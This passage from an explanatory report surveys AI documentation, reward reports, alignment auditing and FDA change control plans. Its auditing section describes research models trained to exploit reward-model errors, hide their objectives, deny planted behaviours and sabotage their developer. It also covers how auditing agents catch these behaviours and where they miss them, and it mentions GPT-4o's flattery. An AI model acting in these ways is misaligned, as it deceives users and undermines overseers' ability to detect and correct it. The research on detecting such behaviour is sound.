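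The framework is weaker at handling changes to a system. It borrows the design history file from medicine, where device makers must document every design change and update their risk analysis as they discover new dangers. Raji and colleagues also recommend continuing to attack a product after launch to find its weaknesses. But they leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit, so the framework does not require a new audit when a reward weight changes. If a company audited one version thoroughly and changed the objective a month later, its report would still accurately describe the old version but not the one in use.

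### Model cards and datasheets

Margaret Mitchell's team proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model, and Timnit Gebru's team proposed datasheets, which accompany a dataset. Auditors collect both kinds of document. On a model card, developers give the model's date, version, type and licence, describe its intended uses and the uses to avoid, and report how well it performs, ideally for different groups of people. In a datasheet, they explain how they collected the data, whether anyone reviewed the collection on ethical grounds, and whether the data concern people.

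Developers tend to describe a model's training but not its limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as of October 2022. More than half of the site's models had no card, although those with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, 17 percent had one on limitations and 15 percent had one on evaluation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) also found that developers rarely covered ethical considerations.

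Lack of time is a poor excuse for not writing a model card, since a Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models took about 40 minutes on each. However, an outsider can describe a model in 40 minutes without learning why its makers built it that way. Code and settings show how a system works but seldom contain the reasons for its design. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a language model left considerably more sections of its cards empty when it could not see the research paper behind each project.

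Later samples of cards look somewhat better. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60 of 100 cards stated out-of-scope uses, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 cards for popular models had sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse. The samples are too different to establish a trend. Companies may also take more care than hobbyists, since *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that companies' cards covered more of the original proposal than cards on Hugging Face did.

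*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that developers often neglect to revise their documents when they update a model, and that the revisions may be too thin to help users anticipate new behaviour. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), however, found that model cards changed in 71 percent of major releases and 80 percent of minor ones. These findings can both be right, because a developer can edit a card by changing only the version number and a test score. Hugging Face keeps the earlier versions of each file, so readers can compare them to see what changed on the card, but they will learn why the model changed only if the developer recorded the reason.

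### Reward reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a series of model cards would not be enough for a system that keeps learning from use. The cards would not explain why the designers chose a particular way of learning, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds. A reward report is a single document that the designers keep revising. It has six sections:

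1. **System details:** who runs the system, and the dates during which this reward applies.
2. **Optimization intent:** the goal in words, the measures included in the reward, other measures that staff watch, and known failures.
3. **Institutional interface:** whom the system affects and how they can contest its decisions.
4. **Implementation:** the reward formula, how staff chose its weights, and where the data come from.
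5. **Evaluation:** the tests, and any unexpected behaviour since release.
6. **System maintenance:** how often staff will revise the report, which events require an early revision, and a change log.

The template puts the designers' intent and the specified objective in one document so readers can compare them. Staff using it are also meant to separate the measures they reward from those they only monitor. That distinction would have helped Facebook, which judged proposed fixes to its "meaningful social interactions" metric partly by their effect on that same metric.

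Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback that designers should document. Control feedback is the system's reaction to its current situation under a fixed rule, as when a chatbot answers the latest message. Behaviour feedback changes the rule itself, as when a company retrains the chatbot on users' ratings. Exogenous feedback occurs when the outside world adapts to the system, as the Polish party did when it made its Facebook posts more negative. Designers can't foresee much of this exogenous feedback, which is the main reason to revise the report after release. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) suggests describing any system that learns from its surroundings in terms of rewards, even if its makers did not use reinforcement learning.

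One of the worked reports covers MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. Users rate films, and the site predicts how they would rate others. As of March 2015, it ordered films by this score:

$$S = 0.9R + 0.1P$$

R is the film's position when the site sorts films by the user's predicted rating, on a scale from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. P is its position on the same scale when the site sorts films by how many ratings each received in the past ten days. Until version 4.0 came out in November 2014, the site used only the predicted rating. Suppose one film has an R of 0.95 and a P of 0.20, and another has 0.90 for both. The old rule ranks the first film higher, but the new rule gives it 0.875 and the second film 0.90, so the more popular film ranks higher.

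The report explains that adding popularity made users more satisfied. It lists the numbers of users, ratings and logins as measures the researchers watch but don't try to maximise. If these numbers change sharply, or many users complain on the site's forum, the researchers will reconsider the design.

Yet the change log omits the new popularity term. The entry for version 4.0 lists the new interface, a choice of recommendation models, a different way of signing up new users, and a new source of posters and trailers. Someone who checked only the log would not learn when the objective changed, although that information is in another section of the same report. Gilbert and colleagues assembled the log from a published history of the site, which may explain the gap. Staff would be less likely to leave such a gap if they had to log each change to the formula before making it.

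The MovieLens data also limit what readers can conclude from the report's statement that nobody has observed the system gaming its reward. The data record when people rate a film, not when they watch it, and the report acknowledges that they are too coarse to detect how recommendations affect viewing.

A second, invented example has a better log. Software advises self-driving cars how to smooth the traffic at a motorway exit in Oakland, California. In April 2021 officials note that it behaves differently around diesel vehicles. They start monitoring diesel traffic but do not change the reward. In May they record far fewer diesel vehicles using the exit. In June residents of nearby Emeryville complain about noisy diesel vehicles on their streets, and the officials use the log to trace the cause. Nothing in the reward concerned diesel, and nobody had wanted to send those vehicles through Emeryville.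 But the log shows that officials knew about the odd behaviour ten weeks before an emergency meeting and had decided to wait.

### A library app in three versions

Suppose a public library lends e-books through an app that recommends them. For each reader and book, the software predicts b, the chance that the reader will borrow the book, and f, the chance that the reader will finish it before the loan ends. A shortened reward report, after two revisions, might look like this:

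| | Version 1, January | Version 2, April | Version 3, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Help readers find books they will enjoy | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Reward | b | b + 0.5f | b + 0.5(f − a), where a is the average chance of finishing a book of that length |
| Reason for the change | | Readers returned 40% of recommended books within a day | The average recommended book had shrunk from 340 pages to 210 |
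| Watched but not rewarded | Number of loans | Length of recommended books | Length, and loans per author |
| Rejected alternative | | Star ratings, because few readers would give them | Going back to version 1, because quick returns would rise again |
| Decided by | Head of digital lending | Head of digital lending | Head of digital lending |

The change log contains one more entry: "June: a librarian reported that recommendations were getting shorter. The head of digital lending postponed any change until after the summer reading campaign."

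The formulas give quite different results for long and short books. For example, a 600-page novel might have b = 0.30, f = 0.30 and a = 0.20, and a novella b = 0.20, f = 0.70 and a = 0.65.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long novel | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Novella | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.225 |

Version 2 puts the novella first because people finish short books more easily, whether or not they enjoy them more. Version 3 compares each book with others of its length, and the novel returns to the top.

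Suppose the long novel's author earns a fee for each loan and lost income over the summer. A model card written in October would give her the current formula and the library's statement of intent, neither of which suggests a problem. She would learn from the log that the app favoured short books from April, that staff knew by June, and that the head of digital lending chose to wait. The log doesn't establish that the library owes her anything, but she would know whose decision to challenge and the reason given for it.

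The log covers only decisions that people made. If the software also retrains every night on the day's loans, an investigator would still need saved copies of the model to find out what it had learned by July.

### Who sets the standard and who keeps the record

A company that audits itself against its own principles can set itself an easy test. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reserves the word "audit" for a check against a third party's standards and calls a check against a firm's own goals an "assessment". By that definition, Raji and colleagues describe an assessment. The Fund points to the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires in some settlements. Google submitted one suggesting perfect compliance for a period when several courts had ruled against it, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

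The defence of declared principles is that they at least give auditors something to check against when there is no agreed standard. A public promise can also have legal consequences. A New Mexico jury, for example, found that Meta had misled consumers about safety. But this legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a promise like "we value fairness" is very hard to break.

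Audit-washing means using an inadequate review to claim credit for good conduct. Even an independent and critical review may change little. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report in 2020 called some of the company's decisions about President Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would not make "every change they call for". Nobody could compel it to do so. The German Marshall Fund concludes that audits need agreed standards and methods, with consequences for firms that fail them.

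The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, doubts that this would be enough. It argues that large companies can treat audits as a routine business expense, and that focusing on audits diverts effort from setting firm legal limits. Companies can also easily disband internal teams. Twitter dissolved its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk took over, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because its harms were too diffuse. Her objection is convincing for the platform as a whole, but less so for narrow questions. For example, an auditor with access could have checked in an afternoon whether halving a post's score moved harmful posts down the feed.

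Outsiders seldom get such access and can usually test only the finished product, because companies protect their training data and earlier models as trade secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that internal auditors can see this material and produce documents for outsiders to check, but their framework does not oblige a company to release anything. Gilbert and colleagues also lacked information when they wrote a reward report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 to learn from users' feedback. Even with help from its designers, they could not say how often Meta would retrain it or what would prompt retraining. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes making the reports part of a certification procedure, so that companies would need them to operate in certain fields. This seems the most promising answer, since a regulator could then refuse an incomplete report.

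Another difficulty with compulsory records is that staff know a candid entry could become evidence. After the K.G.M. verdict, a cautious company lawyer might well advise engineers to write fewer memos. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about how people respond to record-keeping. Of the 58 who saw their organisation change, 50 welcomed it. One said that employees had become more serious about documenting what mattered. But 23 of the 100 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large numbers of entries to meet their performance targets, then changed them back after the audit.

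Employers' other uses of the records may encourage this. In the same survey, 47 percent said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, while 31 percent mentioned legal compliance. People who expect a log to affect their pay have a reason to make it flattering. The respondents came from an online panel and most had no more than five years' experience, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the incentive is plausible. A cryptographic commitment cannot detect an entry that was misleading when it was written, so the library's log is more trustworthy if the librarian who raised the problem can add to it without the head's approval.

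### What AI laboratories publish

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, gives a point for a public change log that clearly describes each change to a model. A developer could earn that point by listing new features without mentioning the reward. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The 2025 index suggests that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little advantage in a high one.

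AI developers have published parts of what a reward report would contain. OpenAI named the added reward in its posts about GPT-4o, but not its weight, and only after the update had failed. OpenAI also issues dated versions of its Model Spec, and Anthropic has published dated copies of the standing instructions for its chatbot, Claude. These let readers follow changes in what the companies want and what they tell their models to do. Cursor's article on Composer comes closest to a record of changed objectives, because it describes changes to the reward and the behaviour that prompted them, but it is a single article, not a continuing log.

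None of these documents lists every change to a reward with its date, its reason and the person who approved it. Someone who suspects a chatbot has become more flattering can compare two versions of the Model Spec, but may find an instruction not to flatter in both.

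## Testing what a model has learned to pursue instead of what its makers meant

Someone who suspects an OpenAI chatbot of flattery can show it bad poetry and ask for an opinion. The reply is better evidence of how it behaves than the company's written instruction against flattery. Researchers have developed this idea into alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for tendencies that its makers did not intend or do not know about. Auditors try to infer the model's learned objective by questioning it, searching its training data, and examining its internal computations.

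It is hard to tell whether such an audit has worked, because auditors who find nothing wrong with an ordinary model may have missed something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere avoided this problem by training a model to pursue a bad objective, then asking teams who did not know the objective to find it.

### The hidden-objective experiment

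Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Some of its predictions are wrong, and a chatbot can earn higher rewards by giving answers that the reward model overrates. Marks's team wanted a chatbot whose objective was to exploit these errors.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the team trained a model, starting from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The team first added invented documents to the training text about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The team then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to act on 47 of the preferences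 without revealing why. The other five can help show whether the model learned to please reward models, because a model that had merely picked up 47 habits would have no reason to act on them.

An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe had found only one example of the model's odd behaviour. To win, a team had to find the objective behind all of it, and three of the four teams did. That is encouraging, but with only four attempts, the usual statistical method puts the true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 percent. The researchers could not run the game again with the same people, who now knew the answer.

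Auditors have investigated this model by testing its behaviour, searching its training data, and using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One behavioural test is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which may reveal things it learned but does not say as the assistant. One interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into features that researchers can label, such as "chocolate in recipes".

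Searching the model's training data mattered most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this model relied crucially on access to that data. Even the sparse autoencoder helped automated auditors only when researchers had built it using the data that contained the invented documents, so it may have worked partly as a complicated way of searching them. This is a problem for outside auditors, who seldom get to see the training data.

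Planting the objective let the researchers check the teams' answers, but it also made the test artificial, because someone had deliberately written documents describing what the teams were looking for. GPT-4o's flattery came from a combination of changes that each looked harmless, and its training data didn't need to include a document saying "flatter the user". An auditor who can find a planted objective may still miss one that built up gradually.

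### Automated auditors

AI agents can repeat the same auditing game hundreds of times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents, introduced in July 2025. The first investigated the model from the hidden-objective experiment and found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

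Pooling helps for a simple reason. If each attempt succeeds 13 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^5 \approx 50\%$$

However, someone still has to recognise the right answer among the four or five given. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so both scores may overstate its ability.

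The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third looks for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried automated auditing on a much wider range of models. They chose 14 behaviours to plant, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism towards AI regulation. For each behaviour they trained four versions of a model, 56 in all. Two versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and two from conversations demonstrating it. Within each pair, one version received weaker training not to admit to the behaviour and the other received stronger training.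 An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that wrote varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that got the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that wrote the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
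| Conversation, plus summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last two rows are surprising, because the agent did worse with an extra tool than without it. Models under the "honesty" treatment often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The agent also overlooked good evidence. One model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and much stronger models are now available, so some of these mistakes may already be avoidable.

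How a model had acquired its behaviour mattered even more. Averaged across the tools, agents succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. They succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger secrecy training, and there no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A system that learns from users' clicks and ratings is not trained on documents describing its new habits, so it probably resembles the harder group more than the easier one, though it would not usually have been trained in secrecy.

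Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training of this kind leaves a small, readable trace inside the model. They also could not remove every oddity the original model already had, so an agent that reported one of these would lose the game even though the oddity was real.

### A rehearsal of a real audit

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tested the audit that the company runs before releasing a model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and included two models that had no sabotage training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he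 classified all five correctly.

The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but the saboteurs didn't stand out in the average scores because even the two innocent models misbehaved fairly often. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A company that showed a regulator only the average scores could therefore unintentionally leave out the most important evidence.

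Unlike OpenAI's expert testers when they examined GPT-4o, Bowman knew what kind of fault to look for. He also had an obvious standard to judge by, since nobody wants a model that deletes its employer's files. Many findings are harder to judge. For example, one of the planted behaviours in AuditBench was withholding information from users who might harm animals, which some companies would consider a fault and others a feature. An auditor can establish that the model does this, but needs the maker's stated intentions or an outside rule to judge whether it should.

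### Turning a model's activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on the training data. While a language model works, it represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Their natural language autoencoder uses two further models. One turns an activation, h, into a written explanation, V(h). The other, R, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training reduces the average of

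$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. An explanation that leaves out something important should make the numbers harder to rebuild.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this on the hidden-objective model. Without access to the training data, agents with the new tool found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents using other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditing agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and read explanations of the model's activity that mentioned "known reward model biases". The success rate is low, but an outsider could match it without seeing the company's data if the company allowed access to the model's activations.

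The tool has also helped researchers investigate a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's explanations suggested that the model had inferred, on very thin evidence, that the user's first language was not English. Researchers then looked for training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found some. Anthropic had presumably always intended the model to answer people in the language they used, but knowing that would not have helped anyone find the bad examples. Once researchers had found them, they could ask who prepared the data and who checked it.

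In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. It never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the explanations of its internal activity. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, turned the edited text back into numbers, and used the difference to adjust the model's activity. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. This suggests that the explanations captured something that influenced the answer, although the researchers note that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

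Other explanations are plainly false, sometimes quoting phrases that do not appear in the conversation, so researchers trust broad, recurring themes more than individual details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying result from a smaller open model. The tool normally starts its training from plausible summaries written by Claude. When researchers started it from implausible statements instead, it rebuilt the activations nearly as well, even though 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is true, and auditors need to confirm it in some other way, as the researchers did when they found the mistranslated examples.

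Anthropic has nevertheless used the tool in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The tool writes a long explanation for every activation it reads, so running it over an entire long conversation is impractical. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic sees a growing need for monitors that inspect activations directly, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down and people who read only a model's output may miss more problems. The tool's explanations are useful for deciding where to look, but a court or regulator should be wary of treating one as proof of what a model was pursuing.

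### Measuring how strongly a system pursues goals

An auditor could measure how persistently and independently a system pursues its objective without trying to discover what that objective is. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose measuring this as "functional intentionality". They are concerned that when a system plans and acts for long periods, its developer may lack the state of mind that the law requires for fault, and its user may be too far from the decisions to be blamed. They do not claim that machines are conscious or should bear legal duties.

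Evaluators would give a system between zero and four points on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose (P):** it behaves as if it has a stable objective.
- **Foresight (F):** it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
- **Volition (V):** it starts tasks that nobody asked for.
- **Temporal commitment (T):** it keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions.
- **Coherence (C):** its steps and explanations fit together.

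The overall score is the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}$$

Evaluators would score the system by giving it planning problems and long tasks that require several tools, and by interrupting it to see whether it returns to its plan. A score below 1 puts the system at level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 begin at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and level 4 begins at 3.6. Systems at higher levels would need more oversight.

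Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises them without being asked, and scores about 3. They suggest that at that level the lawyer should approve important clauses and the developer should limit which changes the assistant can make alone. Developers could also lower the score by giving the assistant less memory or restricting how far ahead it plans. They think systems should generally stay at a level suited to their setting, such as 1 or 2, unless there is a reason to go higher.

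They concede that nobody has validated the test, that human evaluators may disagree, and that a system may behave differently during the test than in use. Even a small disagreement can change a system's level. A system with 14 points in total scores 2.8 and belongs at level 2, but if one evaluator adds one point on one dimension, it scores 3.0 and moves to level 3.

Averaging also hides important differences. A system that scores 3 on everything gets an overall score of 3. So does one that scores 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight, even though it would pursue its goal persistently without foreseeing the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend special limits for systems with this kind of profile, so regulators would have to look at the five separate scores as well as the level.

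A more basic objection is that the score does not measure whether the goal is a good one. Facebook's ranking formula made no plans and started no tasks, so it would probably have scored close to zero for volition and foresight, yet it made a huge number of people's feeds angrier. If regulators scaled oversight to this score alone, they would watch a diligent contract assistant closely and ignore the news feed. Chiappetta and Mahari partly allow for this by letting the thresholds vary with the risks of each use.

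The proposal is more convincing as a way of finding people who should answer for a system. Somebody decided to add memory, planning and access to tools, and an investigator can ask that person what they expected to happen.

### When an audit expires

The models in these experiments all stayed the same while auditors examined them. Companies keep changing the models they sell, so an audit report should identify the exact version examined, ideally with a cryptographic commitment to its weights, instructions and settings.

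A change to the reward or the kind of training data should trigger a new audit, even when staff consider the change small, because OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o were harmful only in combination. New memory or tools should also trigger an audit, even though they don't change the weights. Suppose the contract assistant scores 3 for purpose, 3 for foresight, 2 for volition, 2 for commitment and 3 for coherence, for an average of 2.6, which is level 2. If the developer adds a permanent memory and commitment rises to 4, the average becomes 3.0 and the assistant reaches level 3.

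An audit can also go out of date when a system is moved to new users. The sabotaging models in Anthropic's rehearsal misbehaved mainly on the company's own work, so they would have looked much like the harmless models in tests on unrelated tasks. A company that buys a model audited for customer service and uses it to write software should not rely on that audit.

Auditors' methods can improve while the model and its use stay the same. In one group of AuditBench models, agents limited to ordinary conversation discovered the scepticism towards AI regulation in one attempt out of 16, and with a better tool they discovered it in 15. A clean report from a weaker method should lapse once a stronger one is available. Serious complaints or incidents should also reopen an audit, since they are evidence that the auditors missed something.

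These rules work for a chatbot that changes every few weeks but are much harder to apply to in-service learning. Bowman judged five models in two hours, or 24 minutes each. At that pace, a company producing 144 versions a day would need about 58 hours of expert time a day, just for a light audit for obvious faults. Cursor, which can release a new version of Composer every five hours, would need about two hours a day. So Cursor could plausibly have a person examine every version, while the operator of a fast-moving recommender would have to run automatic tests on each version and call in people when the results changed.

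Automatic tests should compare each version of a model with the last one that people audited, because small changes can add up. Suppose auditors approve a coding assistant that refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests, and each later update lowers the rate by a tenth of a percentage point. After 144 updates the assistant refuses only 75.6 percent, but an alarm set to go off when the rate differs by a full point from the previous version's will never sound. The alarm should also allow for noise, since a test of 1,000 requests has a margin of error of about two points. The company should still schedule full audits at fixed intervals in case the tests measure the wrong thing.

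Before the updates begin, the company should record how large a change is acceptable and who set that limit. If staff wait until they have seen the results, they can set the limit just above the change they measured.

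## Product rules for systems that keep changing

A company that sets its own limit on change can also loosen it. In the United States, makers of medical devices can instead have a regulator approve the limit before sale through a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes the maker expects to make and the test each must pass. European Union law has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply yet. A new EU directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products that changed after sale. None of these rules requires anyone to prove what the designers wanted a change to achieve.

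### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed authorising plans for future changes, and in December 2022 Congress gave these plans a legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker can now change a device without a new application if the change follows an authorised plan.

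FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the agency's advice on writing a plan. The current version, reissued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The maker lists each planned change, and the reason for it, in the description of modifications. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

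The modification protocol covers where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, how it will test the result and how it will inform users. The maker sets the pass marks before it sees any results and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that it can detect small declines that add up over several updates. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

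In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. It is sensible to ask for this because OpenAI tested its changes to GPT-4o separately and missed their combined effect.

The FDA gives several hypothetical examples of changes that fall outside a plan. In one, a maker retrains an intensive-care monitor to improve its sensitivity and finds that it can now also predict a crisis. The maker needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it. In another, software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays learns to spot collapsed lungs equally well, and the maker again needs a new submission. A third maker carries out a change that was in its plan but judges the results against a different reference standard (the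 method of establishing the right answer), so it also needs a new submission. The FDA expects most changes to the plan itself to need one too.

A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The agency does not have to show that the maker meant to break the rules.

### An imaging model that may retrain

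Suppose a company sells software that marks possible wrist fractures on adults' X-rays. The software marks 90 percent of real fractures (its sensitivity) and leaves 85 percent of healthy wrists unmarked (its specificity). The plan lets the company retrain the model on new adult X-rays taken on the same types of machine. A sealed test set contains 1,000 X-rays with a fracture and 1,000 without. Compared with the original, a new version may lose at most 2 percentage points of sensitivity and 3 of specificity, and the company must allow for chance when it checks these limits.

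It does so by counting the X-rays on which the two versions differ. Out of n X-rays, let b be the number that only the new version gets right, and c the number that only the original gets right. The change is d = (b − c)/n, and the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the worst plausible value, is

$$d - 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Update A finds 40 fractures that the original missed and misses 20 that the original found. Sensitivity therefore rises by 2.0 points, though plausibly by as little as 0.5. Update A also clears 25 healthy wrists that the original marked as fractured, but marks 35 that the original cleared. Specificity therefore falls by 1.0 point, and plausibly by as much as 2.5.

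| | Sensitivity (worst plausible) | Specificity (worst plausible) | Change listed in the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | +2.0 (+0.5) | −1.0 (−2.5) | Yes | The company releases it |
| Update B | +3.5 (+1.9) | −2.0 (−3.5) | Yes | The company records a failure and does not release it |
| Update C, for adults and children | +2.0 (+0.5) in adults | −1.0 (−2.5) in adults | No | The company needs a new submission |

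Update B is the best of the three at finding fractures. Its measured loss of specificity is within the 3-point limit, but the true loss could plausibly be larger, so it fails. Update C does as well on adults as update A, but the company also trained it on children's X-rays and wants to sell it for children. Children's bones have growth plates, which can look like fractures, and neither the plan nor the test set covers children. The company has to apply again for update C, even if it sincerely wants to help children.

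Nobody needs to ask why the company made update A, but an investigator would want to know why the company proposed letting sensitivity fall by two percentage points instead of one, and why the FDA agreed. A two-point drop means missing 20 more of every 1,000 fractures.

### A real update with a wide margin

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested a second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. The plan allowed the new version to score up to 10 points lower on sensitivity and specificity, after allowing for chance.

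The new version passed comfortably. Of 300 patients, 83 had the disease, and the new version identified 37 of them while the old one identified 34. False alarms fell from 29 to 26. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1). A version that found three fewer cases than the old one would still have met the 10-point margin, with an interval from about −9.1 to +1.2. But the plan also set minimum scores for the program as a whole, which might have stopped such a version.

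The 300 patients were the same ones on whom the company had tested the first version. This makes for a fair comparison between the two, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a new independent test. Reuse becomes a bigger problem as updates multiply. Suppose a company tries 20 versions whose true performance is exactly at the limit. Each has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

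$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$$

An inspector who read a record of the 19 or so failures would see what had happened. The FDA also lets a maker repeat a failed test if the maker traces the failure to a cause outside the plan, so an inspector should check those explanations too.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent (Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They called this a possible "missed opportunity" and said the barriers were still unidentified. One plausible barrier is that a maker has to know what it will want to change before it sells the device.

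Dabek's team also looked for four elements in each plan: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found all four for 72 percent of the plans. For the rest, a doctor would struggle to find out what the maker may change or how it will check the result.

The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers set limits on the updates. It is doubtful that any authorised device updates itself. When the FDA's guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning they could not change by themselves, and no clear public example of a self-updating device has appeared since. Fibresolve is a locked device that its maker replaced with a newer version. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*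 warns that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. So far, change plans have governed retraining and release, and there is little experience with devices that learn while in use.

### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

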